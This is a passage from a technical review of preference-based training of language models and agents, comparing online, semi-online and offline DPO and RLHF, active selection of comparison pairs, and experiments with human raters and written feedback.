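| Semi-online DPO, s = 5 | 78.7 | 60.7 | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO, s = 1 | 83.1 | 60.1 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 55.0 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

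Offline training fell much further behind here. Semi-online training again came close to fully online training, although with s = 10 it scored about seven points lower on ArenaHard with GPT-4o as the judge. GRPO did worse than online DPO on three of the four measures and better on the last. In further maths experiments, neither using DPO on every pairing of correct and wrong answers nor combining this version with GRPO made much difference. The choice between the two algorithms seems to matter less than whether the answers come from a reasonably recent version of the model.

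Semi-online training works because each training step changes the policy only a little. After ten steps, the writing copy still writes answers that the trained copy might well have written, and DPO can learn from a pair whichever model wrote it. How long the copy stays useful depends on how quickly the policy changes. In the maths experiment, it stayed useful for 100 steps. For instruction following, s = 100 was too unstable to use, probably in part because the penalty for moving away from the reference model was ten times weaker. There were also only 1,000 prompts, so training went through all of them about three times before the copy was updated.

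### Choosing which pairs to ask about

In the experiments so far, researchers asked which outputs to train on. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), also at Google DeepMind, asked instead how much a policy can learn from a limited number of judgements. Their simulated rater was a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. It scored two responses, turned the scores into a probability with the Bradley-Terry formula and chose between the responses at random with that probability. The policy was a much smaller Gemma model with 9 billion parameters. Unlike the golden model in the earlier DeepMind experiment, this rater judged fresh outputs during training.

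They compared four algorithms, each of which fits a reward model to the rater's choices and uses it to train the policy:

- Offline RLHF gathers all its choices on responses from the starting policy, then trains the reward model and finally the policy.
- Periodic RLHF gathers choices in blocks of 25,600. After each block it retrains both models from their starting points on all the choices so far, and the new policy writes the responses for the next block.
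- Online RLHF updates both models after every 64 choices and doesn't start again. For each prompt, the policy writes 16 responses and the rater compares two of them at random.
- Information-directed exploration works like online RLHF but picks the two responses whose comparison should be most informative.

Earlier online methods improved for a while and then suddenly got much worse. Asghari and colleagues prevented this with an "affirmative nudge". Suppose the reward model gives note A a 73% chance of beating note B. The training signal is each note's chance of winning minus one half, so it is +0.23 for A and −0.23 for B. The nudge adds a small positive number to both. A nudge of 0.05 would make the signals +0.28 and −0.18, so training would raise A's probability more strongly than it lowered B's. They show that the nudge works but don't establish why. One plausible reason is that lowering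 the probability of one response as strongly as raising the other's can move probability to text outside the pair, as happens in DPO.

The fourth algorithm chooses pairs using 100 small networks added to the reward model. Each network estimates the chance that one response beats the other, and the algorithm asks the rater about the pair with the greatest variance in these estimates. If all 100 networks give A a 50% chance against B, the variance is zero and the rater's answer would provide little information. If half of them estimate 90% and the other half 10%, the average is still 50%, but the variance is 0.16 and the answer would show which half is closer to the truth. For one prompt, which asked whether a comment was positive or negative, the least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

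Information-directed exploration needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match what offline RLHF achieved with 200,000. This tenfold saving came from several differences between the methods, not just the choice of questions. The offline version lacked the nudge and didn't give the rater fresh responses to compare. It also trained the policy on a random pair of responses for each prompt, while the online versions could pick the best and worst of 16. Asghari and colleagues say they don't aim to give enough detail for others to reproduce the results, which makes it hard to check how much each part contributed.

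#### The thousandfold projection

They also predict that a million choices would match a billion offline, a saving of a thousandfold. This comes from fitting a curve to each algorithm's results:

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b)

Here w is the win rate against the starting policy after n choices, and a and b are fitted to the data. When n equals a, the win rate is 50%. After that, every tenfold increase in choices multiplies the shortfall from 100% by 10^(−b). A shortfall of 30 percentage points shrinks to 19 if b is 0.2 and to 12 if b is 0.4. The advantage of an algorithm with a higher b therefore grows with the number of choices.

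The prediction depends heavily on b. Information-directed exploration goes from 20,000 choices to a million, a 50-fold increase, while offline RLHF goes from 200,000 to a billion, a 5,000-fold increase. For the two methods to perform equally well at both points, b has to be about 2.2 times as high for information-directed exploration as for offline RLHF. If it were only 1.8 times as high, offline RLHF would need about 230 times as many choices to match information-directed exploration at a million, rather than 1,000 times as many.

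The experiment had only 200,000 training prompts, so neither algorithm was tested near the dataset sizes in the prediction. For offline RLHF, a billion choices is 5,000 times more than the experiment had. The curve also lets the win rate approach 100%, which isn't possible on every prompt. If the starting policy already gives the rater's favorite answer, a new policy can at best tie with it, for a win rate of 50%. If that were true of a fifth of the prompts, the overall win rate could never exceed 90%. The tenfold saving was measured, but the thousandfold saving assumes that two curves keep their shape far beyond the data.

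#### A negative result

Choosing pairs by uncertainty doesn't always help. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared random pairs with selected ones in online DPO, using policies of up to 7 billion parameters and judges that ranged from a small, weak classifier to GPT-5. Selection brought no consistent improvement in win rate and took about 20 times as long per cycle, though it did seem to prevent some failures. When a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model was trained to be harmless, it lost much of its general ability in some runs with random pairs but mostly kept it with selected ones. The difference was far smaller for two other models.

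The two results are compatible because the selection rules differ greatly. Oh and colleagues first chose prompts to which the policy gave varied answers, then the pairs of answers with the widest gap in the policy's own implied scores. A wide gap can mean that the policy already strongly favours one answer, whereas Asghari and colleagues looked for pairs on which their networks' predictions differed. Asghari and colleagues also found that online methods without a separate reward model, like the one Oh and colleagues used, weren't competitive with their algorithm. Still, not every measure of uncertainty can be expected to give a tenfold saving.

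### Where stored responses do as well or better

Other experiments were considerably more favourable to stored data. In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained three models with DPO for two rounds, using either stored responses from other models or fresh ones from the model itself in each round. The same reward model labelled both kinds. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, fresh responses were better from the first round, which raised its AlpacaEval score from 24.6 to 34.0, compared with 27.7 for stored ones. For Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model that had been through supervised fine-tuning but no preference training, stored responses were better in the first round, raising its score from 8.1 to 20.8, compared with 13.7 for fresh ones. A second round on fresh responses then raised it to 33.3, compared with 23.8 for a second round on stored ones. Phi-2, the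 smallest model, gained almost nothing from stored responses and got slightly worse with fresh ones.

Sun and colleagues suggest that a model first needs varied examples to learn what people prefer, and later high-quality examples close to what it already writes. A weak model that only compares its own answers may never see a good one. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) notes that online preference training is still limited by what the learner produces. For example, if the chatbot writes only rambling boiler notes, picking the better of two doesn't show it how to write a short one.

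The best source may also depend on the task. Li and Khashabi (2025) found in *SIMPLEMIX* that a model's own responses worked better than stored ones for maths and coding, by 5.7 and 7.0 percentage points. Stored responses from a range of models worked better for creative writing and personal recommendations, by about three points. An even mixture of the two did best overall. With the number of pairs held constant, one Llama-based model scored 20.6 on AlpacaEval when trained on the mixture, 15.2 when trained on its own responses and 14.2 when trained on stored ones. HyPO, the hybrid method described with the theory, scored 18.1.

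Li and Khashabi compared two kinds of stored data, since the model's own responses all came from its starting version, an arrangement that counts as offline in the Meta experiment. Their results therefore don't show that offline training can replace online training. For their other model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the difference on AlpacaEval was under one point. Lanchantin and colleagues started from the same model and got a much larger difference when they replaced the responses as the model changed. The two studies used different prompts and reward models, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that replacing the responses during training matters more than having the model write the initial ones.

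Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) found in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that improving the preferred responses consistently improved DPO, while changing the quality of the rejected ones made little difference. This is a reason to invest in better stored data. They also analyse a simplified form of online DPO in which the preferred responses stay fixed and the policy writes new rejected ones. This amounts to training the policy to copy the preferred responses, so the new rejected ones add very little. Developers who already have excellent answers to copy may therefore gain less from going online.

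This seems to contradict the earlier finding that high-quality responses barely helped, but in that test both responses in each pair came from the same strong policy and were far from what the starting policy would write. The theory that Pan and colleagues use depends on the contrast between preferred and rejected responses, which is small when the two are similar. Contrast can't be the whole explanation, though, because Tang and colleagues also tried pairing responses from two different stages of online training, and these pairs did no better despite their greater contrast. Good stored responses probably help most when the policy could already have written something like them.

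A developer can train offline on data that begin close to the policy by generating them with the starting model. *OffSeeker* (2026) describes an offline method for AI agents that carry out long research tasks, where producing new attempts throughout training is expensive. The starting model attempts each task several times, and the method pairs the two best attempts with the two worst, which gives about 21,000 pairs for DPO.

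### From simulated raters to people

In both DeepMind experiments, the model that simulated the human raters also evaluated the results. A high win rate therefore shows that the policy learned that model's preferences, including any mistakes in them. When Oh and colleagues trained policies on their weakest judge's ratings, win rates measured by that judge often exceeded 90%, but some policies lost more than ten points of accuracy on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. A method that learns a rater's preferences with a tenth of the data may learn the rater's errors just as quickly.

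Lanchantin and colleagues used different models for training and grading in the instruction-following experiment, which is a stronger design. Athene still gave longer answers higher scores, and the policies learned to write them, so the researchers adjusted for length when choosing which version of each policy to test. After online training on Athene's scores alone, the model's accuracy on Math500 also fell from 47.4% to 35.0%, although training on maths problems at the same time prevented the loss. Because a program checked the maths answers against known ones, the maths results are the most trustworthy in this group but the least informative about human judgement.

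The simulated raters also answered immediately. Information-directed exploration updates the models after every 64 choices, so 20,000 choices take about 313 rounds. If people needed an hour for each round, they would have to rate around the clock for 13 days, and training would be on hold for most of that time. Semi-online training makes the wait easier to manage. In the instruction-following experiment with s = 10, raters could have judged 320 pairs in parallel before the writing copy changed. But the full run of 1,500 steps would still need 150 rounds, or five months at one round a day. A reward model can also score every answer to a prompt to find the best and worst, whereas a person would have to read them all.

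Unlike a person, the simulated rater in Asghari and colleagues' experiment also follows a fixed rule. Its choices fit the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, which their reward model also assumes, and its errors are independent. The length of the responses doesn't affect its reliability. For people, the most informative pairs may also be the hardest to judge. For one prompt, the algorithm picked two long explanations of a 1933 order about gold that reached the same conclusion through different reasoning, and a tired rater could easily misjudge them. The least informative pair for that prompt was two nearly identical sentences.

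If the raters' tastes changed, the same problem would arise as in the halving search. Once the 100 networks' predictions agree about a kind of response, the algorithm is unlikely to select it for comparison again. Random comparisons would waste more of the raters' time, but some of them would reveal the change.

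## Experiments with human raters

People's standards change while a model trains, as researchers suspected in some of the earliest experiments with live feedback. In those experiments, a person watched a program play a game or steer a robot, and praised or scolded it as it acted. In later projects, researchers collected comparisons instead, continuously at first and then in batches.

### Praise and blame in real time

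*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). A trainer watches an agent, a program that chooses one action after another, and presses one key for praise and another for blame. The agent learns to predict how much praise each action would earn and takes the action with the highest prediction. Unlike standard reinforcement learning, TAMER doesn't add up the rewards it expects over the rest of the task, because a person who praises an action has already considered its consequences. The agent doesn't learn from moments when the trainer presses neither key, since the trainer may have looked away.

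In fast tasks, an action can be over before a human trainer has time to rate it. In Mountain Car, where a simulated car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, the agent acts about every 0.15 seconds. Knox and Stone assumed that people need at least 0.2 seconds to react, so TAMER spreads the credit for each key press over the period from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier, which covers roughly three actions.

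Nine people trained agents to play Tetris and 19 trained agents for Mountain Car. At least a quarter of each group couldn't program. The instructions on Knox and Stone's *Supplemental site for Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009) allowed about 15 minutes for the real training session. After two practice runs, the Tetris agents cleared an average of 66 lines by their third game, when no other method in the comparison had cleared more than five. But most trainers stopped by the fifth game because they thought they couldn't improve the agent further, while programs that searched for a good policy without a trainer eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, after thousands of games. In Mountain Car, agents taught by the best five trainers consistently beat a standard algorithm, and agents taught by the worst five did somewhat worse than a well-tuned version of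 it.

Knox and Stone suspected that trainers raise their standards as the agent improves, so that the same move earns less praise later. They didn't test this, but they chose a learning method that could follow gradual changes.

### The same step, praised or scolded

In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) studied how people give feedback by asking them to train a virtual dog. The participants, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, had to teach the dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing any green ones. After each step, they set a slider between −50, the harshest punishment, and +50, the most generous reward.

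The dog didn't learn anything. Depending on the group, it spent the first two rounds walking straight through the green squares, taking a detour around them or following the best route. In the third round it took the detour for everyone, so all the participants judged the same first step and only the dog's earlier behaviour differed.

| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean rating of the step | Median |
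|---|---|---|
| Bad (through the green squares) | +9.8 | +24 |
| Tolerable (the detour) | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good (the best route) | −10.8 | −18 |

Participants tended to praise the step if the dog had been bad and to punish it otherwise. Feedback for the bad dog differed statistically significantly from feedback for each of the other two, but the difference between those two was not significant. MacGlashan and colleagues had told participants beforehand whether their dog was bad, "alright" or good, which may have made the effect stronger than it would be for someone who only watched a learner improve.

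This result is a problem for any method that treats praise as a fixed property of an action. If developers pooled the ratings from the first two groups equally, the step would score about −4, which matches neither group's ratings. Stored praise is therefore hard to interpret without a record of how the learner was behaving at the time. Earlier research also found that a learner that tries to collect as much praise as possible may go round in circles to earn the same praise repeatedly.

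MacGlashan and colleagues proposed interpreting feedback as an advantage, which measures how much better an action is than what the learner usually does:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q is the expected total reward if the learner takes action a in situation s and then behaves as usual, and V is the expected total if it behaves as usual from the start. Suppose the route through the green squares is worth 1, the detour 2 and the best route 3. The detour then has an advantage of +1 for a dog that almost always crosses the green squares, −1 for a dog that almost always takes the best route, and zero for a dog that already takes the detour every time. But participants gave that last dog clearly negative ratings. The formula therefore explains why the sign changes, but real trainers were more demanding than it predicts.

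Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), uses the feedback f to adjust the policy directly:

change in parameters = α × f × ∇ log π(a | s)

The last term is the direction that most increases the log-probability of the action, and α sets the size of the step. Any praise, however faint, makes the action more likely, whereas in TAMER faint praise can make it less likely. MacGlashan and colleagues used many quick key presses to teach a wheeled robot to stay still when it saw a ball, and then to move forward when it saw a cylinder. With both in view, the robot correctly stayed still, but after the trainer praised it once, it moved forward. If the robot had learned to expect 10 points of praise for staying and 4 for moving, a single point for staying would count as evidence that 10 was too high, and could pull the estimate below 4.

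COACH taught the robot five behaviours in under two minutes each. TAMER taught it three of them but failed at the two that the trainer built up from simpler parts. However, the trainer was one of the paper's authors and used teaching strategies that COACH was designed for. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended COACH to deep neural networks. Shah, Halpern and colleagues later found in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) that COACH can perform poorly under three kinds of feedback, including feedback that follows the advantage formula. They proposed a variant and proved that it converges for all three.

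### From praise to comparisons

Live praise requires someone to watch the agent throughout training, but an agent may need thousands of hours of play to learn an Atari game. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) reduced the work by training a reward model on occasional comparisons. Contractors watched two clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and either chose the better one, called it a tie or declined to compare them. Meanwhile, the agent kept training on the reward model's scores, and the contractors received new clips as its behaviour changed.

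Each comparison took a rater three to five seconds. The simulated robot tasks needed 700 comparisons each and the Atari games 5,500 each, so the experiments took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. People judged less than 1% of what the agent did. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips in under an hour from 900 comparisons by the researchers themselves, although nobody had written a scoring rule for the task.

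For comparison, a program answered the same kind of question by always picking the clip with the higher true score. On the robot tasks, human answers ranged from half as useful as the program's to equally useful. In most of the games, agents trained on human answers did about as well as agents trained on 40% fewer answers from the program. People did better than the program at teaching a four-legged robot to walk, because the instructions told them to favour clips in which it stood upright. In the game Q*bert, the agent trained by people never got past the first level, possibly because the short clips were confusing.

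Some of the problems arose because contractors gave feedback while the system was training. They answered at uneven rates, which could concentrate their answers in a few stages of training, and one contractor's unusual schedule made progress on a robot task irregular. Each task also had only one training run with human raters, so some of the differences in results may be due to chance.

#### Asking every question at the start

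Christiano and colleagues then tested asking all the questions at the beginning of training. The agents did poorly, and some behaved strangely. In Pong, an agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it repeated the same rally endlessly. The reward model had learned only part of what counted as good play. Early clips probably showed many lost points and few won ones, so the model could learn that missing the ball was bad without learning that beating the opponent was good. Once the agent stopped missing, there were no new comparisons to correct this.

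Christiano and colleagues concluded that people need to give feedback throughout training. But the program supplied the answers in this test, so the result doesn't show whether tired or inconsistent people would have prevented the endless rallies. The conditions were also unusually bad for stored comparisons, because the agents started untrained and their first clips looked little like competent play. A language model already writes fluent text before RLHF begins, so its early outputs cover more of what the trained policy will write.

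### Continuous collection for a language model

Several of the same researchers applied the method to text at OpenAI. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, on four tasks. Raters hired through the data company Scale AI picked the best of four outputs for each prompt.

In the offline version, all four outputs came from the original model. In the online version, new outputs came from the current policy, and the reward model was retrained 19 times as labels arrived. The number of labels that had to be in before training could continue was

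labels = N₀ + (N − N₀) × (1 − (1 − t)²)

where N₀ is the number collected before training, N is the final total and t is the fraction of training completed. Halfway through, 75% of the remaining labels had to be in. If raters fell behind, training stopped and waited.

Raters then compared the finished policies. In each row of the table, both had used the same number of labels:

| Task | Labels for each policy | Preferred online | Preferred offline |
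|---|---|---|---|
| Continue a story cheerfully | 5,000 | 50% | 50% |
| Continue a story vividly | 5,000 | 52% | 48% |
| Summarise Reddit posts | 60,000 | 64% | 36% |
| Summarise news articles | 60,000 | 65% | 35% |

Fresh outputs made little difference on the style tasks but helped with summarization. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that the style tasks may need very little data. Using 20,000 labels instead of 5,000 barely improved the style policies either.

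The size of the online advantage for summaries is uncertain. Each percentage comes from 1,024 prompts with three raters each, so the sampling error is small, but a policy can also turn out better or worse by chance. On the Reddit posts, the online policy with 60,000 labels won only 40% of comparisons against one with 30,000. The extra labels are unlikely to have made the policy worse, so chance can probably shift a result by ten points. The online advantage was 14 or 15 points and appeared on both datasets, so it is probably real. The paper's introduction also gives a different figure for Reddit, 71%.

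#### What the raters rewarded

The online policies mostly learned to copy, taking whole sentences from the original 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news. Raters still preferred the policies' summaries to human-written ones, by 96% to 4% for Reddit and 84% to 16% for news, though they liked the first three sentences of the original even more.

This wasn't what the researchers wanted. Their instructions told raters to penalise inaccuracy but didn't mention copying, and copied sentences are usually accurate. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset and found that 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries contained only claims that the original supported. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that raters looked for copying because it was a quick way to check accuracy. The online policy's win over the offline policy therefore shows that it better satisfied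 these raters, whose standard differed from the researchers'.

Continuous collection made poor raters harder to catch in time. Scale AI checked raters by mixing in questions with known answers, but by the time it identified a poor rater, some of that person's choices might already have trained the reward model. The software was also fragile. A bug in collecting labels, fitting the reward model or training the policy stopped everything, and the researchers often had to switch to offline training to find it.

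One bug reversed the sign of the reward. The instructions told raters to mark sexually explicit text very low, so the policy learned to write nothing else, whatever the prompt. The researchers were asleep at the time and discovered the problem only when training had finished. They later suggested giving every rater a way to stop training.

Ziegler and colleagues had the same problem as the dog trainers. In an early version, raters scored outputs from 1 to 10, and their scores drifted as they got used to the changing policy's outputs. Having raters choose the best of four outputs avoids some of this drift, because they compare each output with the others on the screen rather than with a remembered standard. It doesn't help if what raters look for changes.

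They concluded that the best compromise was to train the policy with a frozen reward model and collect a new batch of labels after each run. Slower collection would leave time to check the labels before training on them.

### Batches, and better-trained raters

A year later, the same group put this into practice in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020). They call their method "offline", but each batch could include summaries from the latest policy, so it is closer to semi-online training by the definitions used here.

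The researchers also managed raters much more closely. New raters went through paid training that sometimes showed them immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Before seeing the original post or comparing two summaries, raters wrote down what they thought each summary meant, which exposed ambiguous wording. Raters could ask questions in a shared chat room, and the researchers held office hours, made occasional video calls and dismissed the weakest performers.

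Raters then agreed with researchers 77% of the time, slightly more than the researchers agreed with one another (73%). These figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, because guessing gives 50% agreement with two options and 25% with four. A fairer measure is (agreement − chance) / (1 − chance), which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect agreement. By this measure, agreement among researchers was 0.48 in the earlier study of Reddit summaries and 0.46 in the later one, so the judgements were probably about equally difficult. Agreement between researchers and raters rose to 0.54, from somewhere between 0.17 and 0.28, depending on which of two figures in the earlier paper is right.

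The results were much better as well. People preferred the larger model's summaries to the human-written ones about 65% of the time after an adjustment for length, and this time the raters' judgements matched what the researchers wanted. But the switch to batches was only one of many changes:

| | Ziegler and colleagues | Stiennon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Continuous | Large batches |
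| Human choices | 60,000, best of four | 64,832, better of two |
| Model size | 774 million parameters | 1.3 and 6.7 billion |
| Starting policy | Mostly GPT-2 untrained on summaries | Trained on human-written summaries |
| Contact with raters | Mostly through Scale AI | Direct training and regular feedback |

The number of choices barely changed, so it doesn't explain the improvement. Better raters, larger models and a better starting policy may all have contributed. The project shows that collecting feedback in batches can work well, but not that continuous collection would have done worse with the same raters and models. Stiennon and colleagues also had no fixed plan for which policies to sample from, and changed their methods as they went.

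#### The case for new outputs, and their cost

"Learning to summarize from human feedback" reports a test that supports collecting new comparisons. The researchers trained several policies against an older reward model, using different KL penalties, and people compared the resulting summaries with human-written ones. Slight optimisation improved the summaries. Further optimisation made them worse even as the reward model's predictions kept rising, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences. Experiments with simulated raters found the same over-optimisation, but here people judged the summaries.

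Collecting more comparisons of the same kind brought only modest gains. Each doubling of the data raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, so going from 8,000 comparisons to 64,000 added just over three points.

However, fresh outputs are harder to judge. The best raters agreed with researchers about 85% of the time on the easiest pairs, such as a model's summary and a human-written one. The weakest raters agreed with researchers about 65% of the time when both summaries came from the same trained policy. As a policy improves, its outputs become more similar in quality, so more comparisons are close. Taking the majority choice of three raters increased agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%, but the researchers usually collected one judgement per pair so that they could cover more pairs.

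Stiennon and colleagues also checked whether raters' standards were changing. Most batches included some pairs that compared a summary from the original trained model with a human-written one. If raters had begun to choose one type of summary more often, that would probably have meant their standards had shifted, but the rate stayed roughly constant. Any project that works in rounds could add this check with little extra work, although it would miss a change that affected both types equally.

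### Weekly rounds at Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic and Meta later used regular rounds of feedback and retraining to train general-purpose chatbots. Bai and colleagues describe Anthropic's routine in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Crowdworkers chatted with a model and chose the better of two replies at each turn. Roughly once a week, the researchers retrained the reward model and the policy, and the crowdworkers began talking to the new version.

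The early data contained few excellent replies, so the reward model was least reliable at the high scores that training pushes a policy towards. Newer policies supplied more replies in that range, but every round also added data, which alone could have explained the improvement. Bai and colleagues therefore trained two policies with about 44,000 comparisons each. The first used only comparisons from the first stage of collection. The second used an even split of comparisons from that stage, a stage in which a reward model had picked the best of several replies to show raters, and the weekly rounds. Crowdworkers preferred the second policy.

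The two datasets had the same number of labels, so comparing them gives better evidence than a simple before-and-after comparison. Still, a third of the second dataset came from the stage with hand-picked replies, and raters in the later rounds may have had more practice. Anthropic also managed its raters less closely than OpenAI did in its summarisation project, and its researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. Weekly rounds apparently help even when many individual judgements are doubtful.

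*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes a larger version of the same approach at Meta. Raters supplied more than a million comparisons in weekly batches, and Meta trained five successive versions of its chat model. Before each new version, raters compared outputs from the latest models, so that the reward model's data reflected what the current policy produced. The reward models became more accurate as batches accumulated. Over time, raters marked more pairs as nearly equal, which is consistent with the drop in agreement at OpenAI when raters compared similar summaries.

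Meta's results don't isolate the effect of fresh outputs, because later versions had more data as well as newer data, and the last one added PPO to a simpler training method. A cleaner experiment would randomly assign the same raters, in the same weeks, to compare either old outputs or new ones, then train several policies on each dataset. Repeating training runs with human raters is expensive, as Ziegler and colleagues had already noted, and the newer online and offline experiments discussed earlier all used models or programs as judges. Published data can't fill the gap either, since Lambert notes that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with all its human preference data and the methods used to collect them.

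### Judgements that aren't stable preferences

OpenAI's summarisation project treated raters' agreement with researchers as a sign of quality. That is reasonable for summaries, where the researchers had defined the task, but Stiennon and colleagues caution against it when people disagree about what the model should do. They recommend hiring raters from the groups the model will affect.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi et al., 2026) argues that some judgements about values aren't preferences. People may answer without having an opinion, form one on the spot based on how the question is worded, or interpret the same question differently. In two RLHF datasets, the inconsistency was systematic. Removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale.

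At OpenAI, by contrast, removing raters who often disagreed with the researchers didn't improve the reward model, and leaving out low-confidence choices made it worse. The difference may come from the questions. Hesitant choices between two summaries are still right more often than not, so they are useful in large numbers. If people tend to call an unfamiliar request harmful because of how the question is worded, more answers only make the wrong result look more certain. Removing inconsistent raters may also remove people whose views differ from the rest. New rounds of comparisons won't fix these problems unless the developers also change the question or check whether the same people give the same answer twice.

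### Live corrections for robots

Live feedback has remained practical in robotics, where a person often has to stand near the machine anyway. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system in which a robot practises a task, such as fitting a part into a circuit board, and a person takes over the controls when it goes wrong. The system learns from these corrections and from the robot's own attempts, and a classifier trained on labelled images determines whether each attempt succeeded. The robots reached nearly perfect success rates after one to two and a half hours of training, and people had to step in less often as the robots improved.

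On average, the success rate was about twice that of imitation learning. Both methods received live corrections, because the imitation method was a version of DAgger in which the person could also take over. The advantage came from letting the robot practise and learn from success or failure. The experiment doesn't show how well the robot would have done with the same number of corrections recorded beforehand. These tasks also have a clear result that a camera can check, unlike a task such as writing a letter to a landlord.

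## Experiments on supervision through dialogue

A person can correct a robot by taking over the controls, but usually has to correct a chatbot by explaining what is wrong. If a tenant writes "this never asks for a repair" about a chatbot's draft, the developer learns what to fix as well as that something needs fixing. Training can't use that comment directly because it needs a text to imitate or a score to increase, so a person or a model has to convert the comment into one of these and may misread it.

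### From a written correction to a training example

Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, used written comments to improve summaries of Reddit posts. They call the method imitation learning from language feedback:

1. A language model summarises a post.
2. An annotator describes the summary's most important shortcoming.
3. A model with 175 billion parameters reads the post, the summary and the comment, and writes five revisions.
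4. The same model judges whether each revision follows the comment, and the developers keep the one it rates highest.
5. The policy trains to write that revision when it sees only the post.

So the tenant's complaint would lead to a revised note that asks for a repair, and training would make the policy more likely to write such a note on the first attempt.

After training on 5,000 revisions, the policy's summaries beat human-written ones 31.3% of the time. A policy trained on human-written summaries won 28.9% of the time, and one trained on the uncorrected summaries won 27.3%. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the advantage over training on human-written summaries may be due to chance. Using a reward model trained on annotators' choices between summaries to pick the best of 64 from an existing model did better than every policy trained on texts alone, although it requires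 generating 64 summaries for each one kept. Picking the best of 64 from the policy trained on comment-based revisions raised the win rate against human-written summaries to 50.8%, so the comments and the choices probably supplied partly different information.

Other evaluators checked whether the revisions dealt with the annotator's main point. The chosen revisions did so 57.4% of the time, compared with 49.6% for a revision picked at random and 30.8% for revisions by a model that hadn't seen the comment. More than four in ten training examples therefore missed the main point, and many of the others might have been right without the comment. The model's misreading of comments wasn't the only cause, since only 74% of the annotators' own ideal summaries dealt with the main point, perhaps because the limit of 48 tokens, or roughly 35 words, left little room.

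The step that chose among the revisions was weak too. The model's choice beat a random one 56% of the time, whereas taking the longest revision would have won 65% of the time. In an easier test, which involved removing up to three named words from a sentence, the 175-billion-parameter models were exactly right less than 40% of the time, and smaller models less than 10%. Current models probably make far fewer such mistakes, but a model that is better at following comments will also follow bad ones more closely.

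#### Ratings, comments and targeted corrections

Xu, Ung and colleagues at Meta (2022) collected several kinds of feedback on the same chatbot replies in *Learning New Skills after Deployment*. Crowdworkers held more than 14,000 conversations with chatbots, most of which could search the web. They marked each reply as satisfactory or not and described any problem. They also identified the step that had failed and corrected it by supplying a better search query, picking out the useful search result or writing a better reply. The conversation then continued with the correction in place, so an early mistake didn't spoil the rest.

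The chatbot learned from each kind of feedback differently. It learned to imitate the corrected queries, search results and replies. Ratings were used to train a second output in the chatbot, which estimates whether each possible next word belongs in a satisfactory reply and so influences which word the chatbot chooses. The chatbot also learned to reproduce the comments, which were marked to distinguish them from ordinary replies.

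The table gives the percentage of replies that people later judged good, for two chatbots with about 3 billion parameters each:

| Feedback used in training | BlenderBot 2 | SeeKeR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.2 | 49.3 |
| Written comments | 37.0 | 51.3 |
| Ratings | 37.8 | 55.5 |
| Better replies | 40.3 | 52.2 |
| Corrections to the step that failed | 42.0 | 56.7 |
| Step corrections and ratings | 47.0 | 59.1 |

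Ratings did at least as well as comments, even though a comment contains more information. The training method is a likely reason, because learning to write the comment "this never asks for a repair" is different from learning to ask for one. Xu and colleagues don't rule out that a better method would get more from the comments. The targeted corrections worked well because the crowdworker had already worked out which step to change and how. If the chatbot searched for the history of boilers, for example, the crowdworker wrote a better search query.

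Giving such precise feedback takes effort, and these people were paid to do it. Xu and colleagues expect that ordinary users might talk to a chatbot less if it kept asking for detailed feedback. Studies of logged conversations try to use the complaints that users make without being asked.

The corrections remained useful for a different model. BlenderBot 3, with 175 billion parameters, trained partly on corrections of the smaller chatbots, and people judged 64.8% of its replies good, compared with 43.0% for a model of the same size that had only seen a few examples in its prompt. BlenderBot 3 had also trained on other conversations, so the difference can't be attributed to the corrections alone.

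#### Using the comment as an instruction

A feedback-conditional policy takes the comment as input and learns to write the answer that received it. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, introduced this method. In the notation used for DPO, with x for the prompt, the trained policy should follow

π(answer | x, comment) ∝ π₀(answer | x) × P(comment | x, answer)

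Suppose the starting policy writes notes A and B equally often, and a reviewer would call A "short and clear" 80% of the time and B 10% of the time. If a user asks for a note that deserves the comment "short and clear", the trained policy should write A with probability 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1), or about 89%. Bad notes are useful in training too, because the policy learns from them what reviewers mean by "rambling".

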